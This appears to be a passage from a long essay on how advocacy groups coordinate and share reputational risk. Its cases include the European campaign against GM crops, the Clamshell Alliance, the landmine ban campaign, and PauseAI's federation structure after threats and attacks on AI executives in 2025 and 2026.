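The campaign influenced a meeting of environment ministers in June 1999, where Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to stop it approving a crop. The Commission could still have approved crops on its own authority, as it had in 1997, but it chose not to force them on governments that were already defying it. By then, supermarkets had made food with GM ingredients hard to sell, so governments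 that blocked approvals had little to fear from food companies.

The freeze lasted until the EU had passed the new rules. Biotechnology companies had come to prefer a common European policy, even a strict one, to differing national bans. In May 2004 the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import. Few European farmers ever grew GM crops, however, and in 2018 they planted around 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

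### Coordination, food scares and retailer competition

The groups coordinated some of this. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had offices in many countries and could copy what had worked elsewhere, and in 1999 a British coalition called the Five Year Freeze united environmental, farming and consumer organisations behind one demand. But no organisation decided which group would do what. Bové's union opposed patented seed for its own reasons, as part of a wider fight against industrial farming.

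The timing depended a great deal on luck. In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people who ate beef. The EU approved imports of GM soya two weeks later. BSE gave Europeans a good reason to distrust officials who told them a food was safe, even though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. The cloning of Dolly the sheep became news in February 1997, and in May 1999, a month before the ministers met, Belgium discovered dioxin in chickens and eggs.

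Competition between retailers also added to the pressure that campaigners put on them to drop GM ingredients. In a hypothetical market with five supermarket chains, a separate supply of GM-free soya costs £5 million a year, split equally among the chains that use it. A chain that keeps GM ingredients loses £0.5 million in sales for each rival that has dropped them.

| Rivals that have dropped GM ingredients | Cost of joining them | Sales lost by not joining |
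| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | £5 million | £0 |
| 1 | £2.5 million | £0.5 million |
| 2 | £1.7 million | £1 million |
| 3 | £1.25 million | £1.5 million |
| 4 | £1 million | £2 million |

Campaigners have to persuade the first three chains, which would lose money by switching, but the last two switch to protect their sales. The real sequence was roughly similar. A year passed between Iceland's announcement and the Sainsbury's alliance, and then other chains followed quickly. It also helped that shoppers gained almost nothing from GM soya, so a supermarket lost little by dropping it. A company that relies on AI to answer its customers would find it harder to drop.

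The crop-pullers' contribution is the hardest to estimate. The supermarket chain Iceland made its decision before GenetiX Snowball's first action, so that group can't have caused it, though the action at Nérac came earlier. Destroying plants kept the subject in the news and ruined some field trials, which raised the companies' costs regardless of public opinion. Food scares and press campaigns were also increasing public opposition, and nobody ran a comparison that could separate the causes.

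A comparison with the United States suggests that the European campaign's success depended heavily on circumstances. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth made similar arguments in the United States, yet American farmers planted more GM crops almost every year. The country had no food scare on the scale of BSE in the late 1990s, and its states could not hold up a national approval as European governments could hold up an EU one. But food scares alone would not have stopped GM crops in Europe, because BSE did not involve GM crops and someone had to connect the two issues. European campaigners had been criticising GM crops since the 1980s, so they were ready to make that connection when BSE made the public more willing to listen.

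## When one group's action harms the others

Free-riding leaves a movement with too little useful work, because the group that does the work gets only part of the benefit. Harmful actions can be too common for a similar reason, since the group that takes them suffers only part of the harm.

Suppose six groups want the same technology halted, and one of them plans a stunt that would bring it 10 units of benefit in donations and new members. The stunt would also annoy the public, and each group would lose 5 units through reduced sympathy, or 30 in total. The group that stages it would gain 5 overall, and the other five would lose 25 between them. A single organisation in charge of all six would refuse, because it would lose 20 overall. The group acting alone would refuse only if the total damage exceeded 60.

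### Shared reputation

The other five groups suffer only if the public holds the stunt against them too. In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described the same problem among companies and said that companies could share a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody controls, such as a fishery. Barnett and King (2008) explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that a reputation commons exists when one firm's actions change what outsiders think of the others. This would not happen if outsiders could judge every firm separately.

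After one company recalled a drug, shares in 50 rival firms fell by 1 per cent on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled faulty cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them.

Barnett and King studied the American chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and executives at other companies found that the public now feared their plants too. The industry responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Barnett and King measured how the share prices of other chemical firms moved in the days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Accidents did more harm to other firms after Bhopal than before it, and less harm once the code existed. Fading memories of Bhopal might explain some of the improvement. But the code seems to have reduced the harm from accidents at its members' plants in particular,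 which is harder to explain that way.

Campaign groups differ from chemical firms in several ways. Chemical firms use similar processes, so an accident at one is evidence about the rest, but a blockade by Stop AI reveals little about how PauseAI's volunteers behave. No firm wants an accident, but a group may choose a disruptive tactic because it expects the tactic to work, and moderate groups sometimes gain from comparison with radical ones. A company also knows who its employees are, while anybody can claim to act for a movement, and the movement's opponents have a strong incentive to accept the claim.

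Outsiders sometimes confuse the AI groups with one another. When Stop the AI Race announced a march past three AI companies, the San Francisco news site SFist illustrated its report with a photograph from Stop AI. The text distinguished the two groups, but a reader who only glanced at the page might have mistaken one for the other.

*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its worst member. If the same were true of campaign groups, the careful ones couldn't make up for a single reckless one. This view is probably too pessimistic for a movement whose groups the public already knows by name.

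### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also harm the others while thinking only of the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who can each take a step alone and want to take it only if it would do good overall. If the step is harmful, it will still happen if just one person overrates it, and this becomes more likely as the number of people who could take the step grows.

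If each of N actors has a chance p of wrongly judging the step worthwhile, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one takes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five groups each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 59 per cent. At least one group therefore takes the harmful step 41 per cent of the time.

| Groups that could act | All judge correctly | At least one takes the harmful step |
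| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

None of these groups is reckless, since each is right nine times out of ten. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other landowners could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

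The figures depend heavily on the groups judging independently. If five groups read the same forums and always reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistake would stay at 10 per cent, but all five would make it together. Real groups are presumably somewhere in between. The model also assumes that everyone has the same idea of the common good. A step that wins copyright protection and delays a treaty might be a mistake for PauseAI and a success for an illustrators' union.

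The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten groups must all approve a joint statement that would help them, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, at least one will block it 65 per cent of the time.

### Talking, voting and deferring

The simplest remedy is for groups to talk before they act. A group planning a protest at a ministry might learn that another group has a meeting with the minister that morning. But groups may not know who else is considering the same step, and telling twenty organisations about a secret plan makes a leak likely. Groups may also still disagree after sharing everything they know.

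A group that can't consult anyone can still ask for stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, a single actor should go ahead whenever it estimates that the step is worth more than zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation in practice, but people can still follow the general advice. A group that is alone in favouring a plan should consider that it may be the one that has made the mistake.

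The third remedy is to defer to an existing law or custom, or to hold a vote and keep to the result. With five groups that each have a 10 per cent chance of error, a majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent when any group can act alone. A group that can't hold a vote can imagine how one would go. American biologists used a form of deference in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. They resumed under agreed guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in California the following February.

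It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries considering a project to cool the climate, one of which wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The other four might reasonably exclude it from the vote. Campaign groups would have the same problem with a member that voted on a blockade it intended to hold regardless.

Deference also has a drawback, because the lone group may be right. Suppose a step would help the movement, but each group has only a 40 per cent chance of recognising its value. If any of five groups can act alone, somebody takes the step 92 per cent of the time. If three of the five have to agree, the chance falls to 32 per cent.

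Bostrom and colleagues discuss this objection using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may more easily remember the lone actors who turned out well than the ones who did damage, and that a vote among a wider public might have supported him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, argues that people already conform too readily, out of loyalty or fear of punishment, and that another rule favouring conformity would mostly hinder progress. One reader of the post suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise.

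PauseAI might have lost such a vote itself. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who work on AI safety commonly doubt whether a public movement is worth building. If those people had the same doubts in 2023, and PauseAI's founder had deferred to them, he wouldn't have started the group.

Groups therefore have most reason to defer when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, and others would suffer for it. A group can stop handing out a bad leaflet, but if it injures someone, it can't undo the injury, and the other groups will be held responsible too.

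### Distance, disavowal and codes of conduct

A group can't order another group to stop, but it can distance itself by using a different name, running separate online channels and holding its own events. It then loses the larger crowds and shared contacts that a coalition would bring.

Groups can also agree on a code of conduct, though a code without penalties may attract members who want the good reputation but don't intend to change. King and Lenox concluded from an earlier study of Responsible Care that such codes are hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Companies that joined did not reduce their pollution faster than companies that stayed out. In a movement, the most likely sanction is exclusion from the next joint event. Even that may be hard to impose, as members of the Clamshell Alliance, an American anti-nuclear group, found when they split over how far their protests should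 go.

The Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* quotes King's view that self-regulation works only if outsiders reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones. Donors and journalists could do this for campaign groups, for instance by asking a group to share its code and say when it last enforced it.

Public disavowal is the quickest tool and the easiest to fake. A group that secretly approved of an attack would condemn it in much the same words as a group that was horrified. According to Barnett and King, a firm's membership of a scheme is informative to outsiders only if bad firms would find it too costly to join and an independent body checks compliance. By the same reasoning, a disavowal deserves more belief if the group had published a rule against such attacks beforehand, had already expelled someone for breaking it, or gives details that the police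 could show to be false.

A disavowal can also alert people to a connection they didn't know about. Suppose a man accused of an attack once attended a group's meeting, and 100,000 people know this. The group issues a statement that reassures 60,000 of them. The statement also reaches 300,000 people who hadn't heard about the meeting, and 30,000 of them become suspicious. On balance, the statement still leaves 30,000 fewer people suspicious of the group. If only 20,000 had known about the meeting, the statement would have reassured 12,000 and made 30,000 suspicious, and the group would have done better to respond only to reporters who asked.

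A published rule against violence avoids some of this problem because it doesn't have to mention anyone in particular. It is also more useful before an attack than after one.

### Threats and attacks since November 2025

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. Matrice Jacobine (2025), in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*, quotes WIRED, which had seen an internal company message alleging that a man previously associated with Stop AI had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". A longer extract from the WIRED report, in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, adds that the company told employees to remove their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with its logo. The police also described the threat as alleged.

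Goldman also reports an allegation that Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. He then disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026.

The most serious case is an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas the same day, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports the FBI's claim that he was carrying a document about the danger of AI that discussed killing Altman and listed other executives and investors. The man's lawyer said that he had been in a mental health crisis and that the case was a "property crime, at best". He pleaded not guilty, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech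 Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026).

Some other incidents have a weaker connection to opposition to AI, or none that anyone has established:

- Three days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note against data centres.
- Two days after the attack, police detained two people over a shot fired near Altman's home and booked them for negligent discharge. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026) treats this as a sign of a backlash against AI, but reports no motive.
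- On 15 April a man got into Anthropic's lobby and said that one of its executives was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. Ellis and colleagues report that this ended without violence or an arrest.
- In September, vandals smashed windows at Mila, the Canadian AI institute, and left graffiti about burning data centres. Mila helps to run the Pro-Human AI Coalition, so the vandals had damaged an organisation that wants safer AI.

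Formosa Deportiva reports that far-left or anarchist groups have claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany. It also reports that a protester was jailed in August for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. The blockade was civil disobedience and doesn't belong in a count of violent acts.

Such a count can include even a lawful protest. In July two groups placed body bags outside OpenAI's headquarters to protest against its work for the American military. Dellinger (2026) explains in *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* that the bags weren't a threat, but the article's headline is about executives who increasingly fear for their lives.

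### How the groups responded

The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had a real but slight connection to PauseAI. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), published before any verdict, first described him as probably a follower of the group. PauseAI replied that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, had posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. Moderators had warned him about one message. After the attack they banned him, and one moderator began deleting his posts, as they normally did after a ban, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them.

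This disavowal was better than a simple condemnation, which PauseAI also issued. The police could check the number of messages, and the warning came before the attack, when PauseAI had nothing to gain from it publicly. Deleting posts could have looked like a cover-up, so PauseAI was sensible to mention the deletion before somebody else did. Silence wouldn't have hidden the connection, because journalists had already reported it.

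Stop AI said that the same man had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would. It also said that it had always kept to non-violence, and that it had removed its founders in 2025 after they made "provocative statements regarding violence". A group gives up a lot by removing two founders, so the removal is fairly good evidence that Stop AI's current leaders are committed to non-violence. But it also makes it harder to accept that the group always was. The economist Jean Tirole showed in 1996 how newcomers to an organisation can continue to suffer for what earlier members did, and Stop AI's current leaders seem to be in that position.

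The movement's critics also influence how far blame spreads. After the November lockdown, Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* put part of the blame on people who warn of extinction. After the April attack, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. His colleague Jason Wolfe publicly objected to labeling all critics "doomers", though he viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full. Altman wrote that much of the criticism came from sincere concern and that he welcomed good-faith criticism.

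PauseAI argues that people with no peaceful way to act on their fears are more likely to act alone and violently. This is plausible, but PauseAI has an interest in saying so because it offers a peaceful way to act. The man accused in April had found two such groups online and, if the charges are true, neither was enough to stop him, though we can't know how many other people might have turned violent without these groups.

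### PauseAI's rule and Pull the Plug

Da Rui and Fournes write in their 2026 appeal that PauseAI will not ally with anyone it expects to "foster violence or to employ tactics that undermine our longer-term objectives". The part about violence is fairly clear, but the part about tactics could cover almost anything PauseAI thinks unwise.

Pull the Plug is a good test because it organised the February 2026 march with PauseAI's British branch and later took up disruption. In September one of its members interrupted a panel at an AI event in London. According to the Turkish news report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*, she asked whether anyone in the room had ever been given a vote on AI, and kept speaking until staff removed her. A video of the speech got 153,000 likes on Instagram. In October the members who unfurled a banner at the Nvidia executive's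 dinner also shouted slogans and were wrestled out of the door.

Neither action was violent or gives reason to expect violence, so Pull the Plug meets the first half of the rule. The second half depends on whether interrupting a dinner hurts the campaign for a pause. Fournes has called direct action "extremely counterproductive" and predicted that it would let AI companies dismiss the whole movement as criminals. If he meant all direct action, another joint march would break the rule. But Formosa Deportiva quotes him right after describing an activist who had glued herself to roads in earlier climate protests, so he may have meant that kind of tactic. The two groups marched separately that autumn, though the reports do not cite the rule as the reason.

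The case for deference is weak here because the speech, if it was a mistake, was a small one, and Pull the Plug can stop making speeches. The incentive problem is more realistic, since Pull the Plug keeps the Instagram followers while PauseAI may share any annoyance. PauseAI could deal with that by declining joint events for a while. Denouncing Pull the Plug would remind people that the two groups had marched together, and would make a banner at a dinner sound comparable to the attack on Altman's home.

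A more precise rule would help both groups. PauseAI could refuse to work with any organisation that, in the past year, had injured someone, damaged property or praised doing either, and decide about other tactics one event at a time. It could also list the tactics that would end a joint event, such as blocking a road. Pull the Plug would then know before acting whether it would lose a partner.

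## Ways to coordinate without a central authority

A rule about joint marches could be enough for PauseAI and Pull the Plug, but groups that want to campaign together for years also need a way to make decisions and to deal with members who ignore those decisions. Movements have tried at least five arrangements for doing this.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What binds members | What a defector loses | How it tends to fail |
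| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus among local groups | Everyone, unanimously | Shared training and loyalty | Friends and a place in the next action | Deadlock, or a rushed decision that members reject |
| Umbrella campaign | A small committee on the joint demand, members on everything else | One demand that all of them want | A seat at the campaign's meetings and in its delegation | Quarrels over credit and money |
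| Hub organisations | A few well-connected organisations | The hubs' reputation and contacts | Attention | Hubs overlook a good cause |
| Federation | A central team on name and message, chapters on local work | A charter and a licence | The name and shared tools | Chapters drift, or can't remove bad leaders |
| Steering by funders | Whoever awards the grants | Grant conditions | The next grant | Groups do what pays instead of what works |

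Most real movements mix these.

### Consensus at Seabrook

In July 1976, Concerned Citizens of Seabrook and 14 other citizens' groups formed the Clamshell Alliance, as The Harvard Crimson reported the following spring. They wanted to stop construction of two nuclear reactors at Seabrook, a small town on the New Hampshire coast. They followed the example of Wyhl, West Germany, where 28,000 protesters forced their way onto a reactor site in 1975, occupied it for more than a year and got the plant cancelled.

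Police arrested 18 people at the Clamshell Alliance's first Seabrook occupation, 180 at the second and 1,414 at the third, in April 1977. Many of the 1,414 refused bail and spent two weeks in National Guard armouries, where they kept making decisions by consensus. Downey (1986), in *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, counts about three dozen similar alliances formed around the country over the next year. He attended the Alliance's meetings in 1978 and 1979 and later interviewed former members.

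Members discussed a proposal in their local groups, and each of the 13 regions sent a delegate, called a "spoke", to report the result to a monthly Coordinating Committee. If the regions disagreed, the spokes took the question back to their regions. Congresses every few months dealt with the largest questions. A majority could not overrule a region, so no region had to take part in something it opposed. But unanimity among 13 regions is hard to reach. If each has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, all 13 will accept it only about half the time.

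More than 5,000 people trained for a fourth occupation in June 1978. Thomas Rath, the state's attorney general, then offered the Clamshell Alliance the site for a legal rally if it called off the occupation. Cindy Girvani Leerer, who sat on the Coordinating Committee, gives an account in the Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*. The regions considered the offer in the usual way and refused it. Newspapers then warned of a violent invasion, and all but one of the local landowners who had promised campsites withdrew. With a deadline approaching, the committee held an emergency meeting and accepted the offer without asking the regions again.

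The rally was peaceful and drew 18,000 to 20,000 people, but many members felt betrayed. Downey records charges of elitism and hints that some members were police agents. The Alliance had adopted an emergency procedure that spring, but it was meant for a case in which police arrested the committee, and nobody seems to have asked what else might count as an emergency.

An opponent can exploit a slow procedure by setting a short deadline. If consultation takes three weeks and an offer expires in one, the members must either let the offer lapse or break their own rule. Leerer writes that police spies had told Rath how divided the Alliance was, so Rath probably foresaw some of the trouble his offer would cause.

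Members also disagreed about cutting the fence around the site. The Alliance's founding statement allowed "means which put life before property", and both sides quoted it. Some thought cutting a fence to stop a reactor fit that description. Others thought destroying property was violence, or that it would lose them public support. When a congress failed to approve fence-cutting in 1979, supporters of the tactic, many of them from the Boston area, left and formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook.

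They lost very little by leaving. They kept their friends and their training, and anyone with bolt-cutters could get through the fence. They also took shields and grappling hooks to their occupations, and the police fought them off instead of making mass arrests. According to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, by a former member of the Alliance's staff, the public now saw the state's behaviour more favourably than the protesters'. The writer sympathises with the side that stayed, but one would expect a shared reputation to suffer in this way when a group can leave and act alone against the same target.

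Downey says both organisations had disbanded by the end of 1981, whereas NH Radical History describes a gradual end after the plant got its operating permit, around 1990. Downey may be describing the New England-wide alliance, and NH Radical History the New Hampshire activists who kept its name. One of the plant's two reactors opened in 1990, but the other was cancelled and the plant's main owner went bankrupt. The accident at Three Mile Island and a state campaign over electricity prices contributed to this, and the occupations may have too.

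### Freeman's hidden leaders

Jo Freeman, an American feminist and political scientist, had written about leaderless groups a few years earlier in "The Tyranny of Structurelessness". Many women's liberation groups of the time refused to have officers or rules. Freeman argued that a group without a formal structure always develops an informal one. Some members are friends who talk between meetings and arrive with their minds made up. Because the group officially has no leaders, nobody can vote these people out or even complain about how they lead. Journalists also want someone to quote, so they pick a spokeswoman whom the group never chose and can't replace.

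To make power visible, she proposed that a group assign specific tasks to specific people, hold them accountable, rotate the jobs, and give everyone the same information.

The Clamshell Alliance fits this argument only in part. It had delegates, a committee and compulsory training, so it was far from structureless. Downey puts more weight on members' belief that equality was the Alliance's whole identity, which made any faster way of deciding look like a betrayal. If he is right, better rules might not have helped, because members would have refused to adopt them.

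Freeman's point about unacknowledged power applies to June 1978. The activists from the coast formally had the same voice as everyone else, but they had more influence because they knew the landowners, whose fields were needed for a well-organised occupation. Leerer, one of the coastal activists, says they "pushed through" the cancellation. If the Alliance had had a written rule that local residents could veto an action in their town, members from Connecticut and Maine might still have been disappointed, but they would have known about the veto before they spent months preparing.

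### The campaign to ban landmines

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. They hired a coordinator, Jody Williams, and formed a steering committee. By 1997 more than 1,000 organisations had joined.

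Members agreed on one demand, a complete ban on the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Each member raised its own money and chose its own methods. A medical charity could publish figures on amputations while a veterans' group lobbied Congress, and neither needed permission. The committee had to decide only a few things, mainly the wording of the demand and what to say at international conferences. Groups could therefore join without giving up much autonomy or staff time.

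A member that rejected the joint demand would have lost its place in the campaign's delegation, which governments increasingly admitted to meetings. This gave small charities a selective incentive to support the demand, but it mattered less to Human Rights Watch, which could get meetings by itself.

Governments had first discussed mines under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one country could block any change. In May 1996 they agreed on new limits but not a ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban. The countries that accepted could negotiate without the others, and at the final talks in Oslo they could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and pulled out when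 it couldn't get them. The campaign had insisted on a ban without exceptions, and 122 countries signed one.

The campaign and Williams each received half of the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn, which caused the worst quarrel in the campaign's history. Members argued over whether one person should get as much credit and money as 1,000 organisations, and relations broke down between Williams and the veterans' foundation that had employed her. The campaign was so loosely organised that it had to acquire a legal form to receive its half. A structure with so few rules may have worked so well until then because the members had almost nothing to divide.

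The campaign survived the quarrel, partly by taking on the work of monitoring whether countries were keeping to the treaty. It published its first report, *Landmine Monitor*, in 1999. It can't force countries to comply. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and five countries on or near Russia's border, including Finland and Poland, have announced since 2025 that they are leaving.

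### The same structure against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots copied this model. Human Rights Watch and several other veterans of the landmine campaign helped launch it in April 2013. It began with a coordinator and a steering committee, and its one demand was a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. It now has more than 250 member organisations.

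Governments began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, under the same convention and consensus rule that had disappointed the landmine campaign. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons and 3 voted against. But General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and the convention's expert group still had to agree on every element of a possible treaty by consensus. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026, where a single government could again prevent a deal.

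The landmine campaign got its treaty five years after it began. The later campaign against autonomous weapons had much the same organisers and structure but no treaty after thirteen years, so structure alone can't explain the first campaign's success. Landmines were an old, cheap weapon that many armies could do without, and photographs of injured children were easy to find. Autonomous weapons are new, and the countries that expect to be good at making them would lose the most from a ban. Austria and others have pressed for a treaty, but no government has yet done what Canada did in 1996. Groups that want to halt frontier AI resemble the second campaign much more than the first in this respect.

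### Hub organisations

A cause usually needs the approval of a few large organisations before it can become a campaign. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied how this happens in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) and earlier articles. She and her colleagues surveyed people who worked on human rights and war, traced links between their organisations' websites, and discussed with staff why they had taken up some problems and ignored others.

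A few organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, were hubs with far more connections than the rest. Smaller organisations, donors and diplomats took a cause seriously when a hub adopted it, but causes that the hubs declined tended to stay obscure, however much harm their supporters could point to. Hub staff asked whether a cause fitted their existing work, was already being handled by someone else, or would upset their allies.

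The campaign against killer robots shows how much a leading organisation's approval can help a cause. Four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 but got little attention from the main disarmament organisations. Human Rights Watch published a report on killer robots in November 2012. The campaign began within five months, and governments held their first talks a year later. Campaigners against depleted uranium in ammunition had been organising since 2003, but the leading organisations never took up their proposed ban.

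Hubs coordinate a network without giving orders. Suppose 40 small groups can each support one of five causes. If they choose separately, each cause may get about eight groups, which may be too few to succeed. If a hub announces which cause it will work on, that cause may become a focal point, with 25 groups following because each expects the others to.

A hub can pick badly. If one hub has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good cause, three hubs that judge independently would all reject it about 3 per cent of the time. But hubs talk to each other and worry about the same donors, so the risk that all three reject it is probably closer to 30 per cent than to 3. A small group that disagrees with the hubs can carry on alone without any formal penalty, but others may ignore it.

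Among the AI groups, the Future of Life Institute is the closest to a hub, since it wrote the pause letter and assembled the Pro-Human Declaration. PauseAI also depends on its funding, which makes the institute harder to ignore.

### PauseAI's federation

PauseAI used to work somewhat like the groups Freeman described. Da Rui and Fournes write that about twenty people shaped its direction, and different ones turned up to each meeting. PauseAI made many of its decisions on a sprawling chat server. In an earlier description, PauseAI said that national groups were responsible for their own strategy and that their leaders met regularly. It also listed teams of volunteers, each with a leader.

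PauseAI's new structure is much more formal. An executive team of three paid directors sets strategy and allocates money, and a board approves the strategy and the annual budget. Experienced volunteers can join an advisory council by invitation and argue with the executive team, but they are expected to accept its decisions. Members therefore know who is in charge, which was Freeman's first concern. Her second was that members should be able to hold leaders to account. That depends mostly on the board, because members don't elect the executive team.

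The federation charter that PauseAI (2026) dated 26 March promises chapters "significant local autonomy". It distinguishes chapters, which can run long campaigns and have a stable core team, from informal local groups, which need approval before PauseAI lists them on its website. Da Rui and Fournes describe the rules that hold the federation together:

- **Shared documents:** Every chapter adopts the same values, mission, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It can add to them but not contradict them.
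- **Brand licence:** A chapter uses the PauseAI name under an agreement that the global organisation can revoke.
- **Press requests:** Local groups pass regional media requests to their national chapter. Chapters pass important or national ones to the communications director.
- **Shared tools:** The global organisation intends to own the web domains and social media channels that chapters depend on, so that it can withdraw them. It hadn't finished this by mid-2026.

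PauseAI also sets monthly targets in its guide for national groups. A chapter with up to 20 active members should bring in at least five new sign-ups, and one with more than 50 should bring in at least 20. Each chapter should also collect 20 signatures, hold a social event and carry out one campaign action. If a chapter misses its targets for three months without explanation, the organising director gets in touch, and the chapter may get help or go back to being an informal community.

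### Whether a revocable licence is a central authority

The licence gives the global organisation authority over the name, but the organisation can't fine a chapter or make its members attend a march. A chapter that quits keeps its volunteers, its bank account and, in many countries, its own legal entity. A chapter that wants to stay has to obey the global team on anything the team considers essential.

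How much this matters depends on what the chapter would lose. Suppose a small chapter gets 8 of its 10 monthly sign-ups through PauseAI's website. Without the licence, it would lose those 8, while a chapter that finds 30 of its 40 monthly recruits itself would keep three-quarters of them. PauseAI France has paying members, its own website and its own employees, so it could probably survive under another name. A new chapter in Romania or Spain might not. The licence therefore gives the centre the most control over chapters that depend on it heavily, which are also the least able to embarrass it.

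PauseAI also pays the directors of chapters it considers strategically important, so in those countries it can stop paying the director as well as withdraw the chapter's right to use its name. This makes it a central authority in the ordinary sense, though a limited one that chapters accept by joining. The independent groups in the wider movement have not accepted any such authority.

PauseAI's authority does not extend to PauseAI US, a separate organisation that shares its name, even though PauseAI's guide counts the United States among its national groups. In 2026 PauseAI publicly disendorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. Readers replying to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quoted its reason, that attacks on people's character conflict with its commitment to non-violence. Some agreed that the two had to separate, but several thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's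 character as violence. PauseAI apparently had no licence for the name that it could revoke. One reader said that in PauseAI's position he would probably rename his own organisation to distance it from PauseAI US, and another worried that this would reward the group that kept the name.

By 2026 both organisations had spent years making "PauseAI" known, and neither could easily give up the name. A founder who expects other groups to use a name should therefore decide who owns it before anyone else has built a reputation on it.

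### What the 12-chapter campaign tested

PauseAI's first coordinated campaign involved 12 chapters and was timed around the AI summit in India. Da Rui and Fournes consider it a successful test of their infrastructure. It showed that chapters in different countries could send the same message in the same weeks. It also gave PauseAI its first figures on how many people took part, because supporters used a shared tool that let them write to their representatives in under a minute.

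This is little evidence of the charter's effect, however, because the summit took place in February 2026 and the charter is dated late March. Da Rui and Fournes themselves say that the public work of early 2026 was mostly planned before the federation model was introduced. So the chapters cooperated before they had a finished rulebook, probably because they already agreed and the task was easy.

The next campaign, about AI and jobs, was a better test of local autonomy. The French chapter ran a public survey, recruited six partner organisations and held demonstrations in three cities. It also designed its own campaign around the G7 summit and packaged it for other chapters to copy. Chapters can also help the whole federation. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the British chapter ran a two-day training event in Brussels on behalf of the global organisation.

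Regular contact may help groups coordinate as much as the formal rules, such as licences, do. At a meeting of national representatives, an Australian volunteer proposed ethical-investment guidelines that would take account of the risks companies create. Within minutes, someone who had worked on climate change warned that companies might use them to look responsible without changing anything, and gave examples.

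The hard test will come when a large chapter wants to do something the centre forbids, such as ally with a disruptive group, and has enough members to leave.

### Steering by funders

A funder can coordinate groups that would never join a federation. It can pay two groups to share a researcher, refuse to fund a third for work that someone is already doing, or require grant holders to meet every month. The groups don't have to accept one another's authority, and the funding gives each a strong reason to take part.

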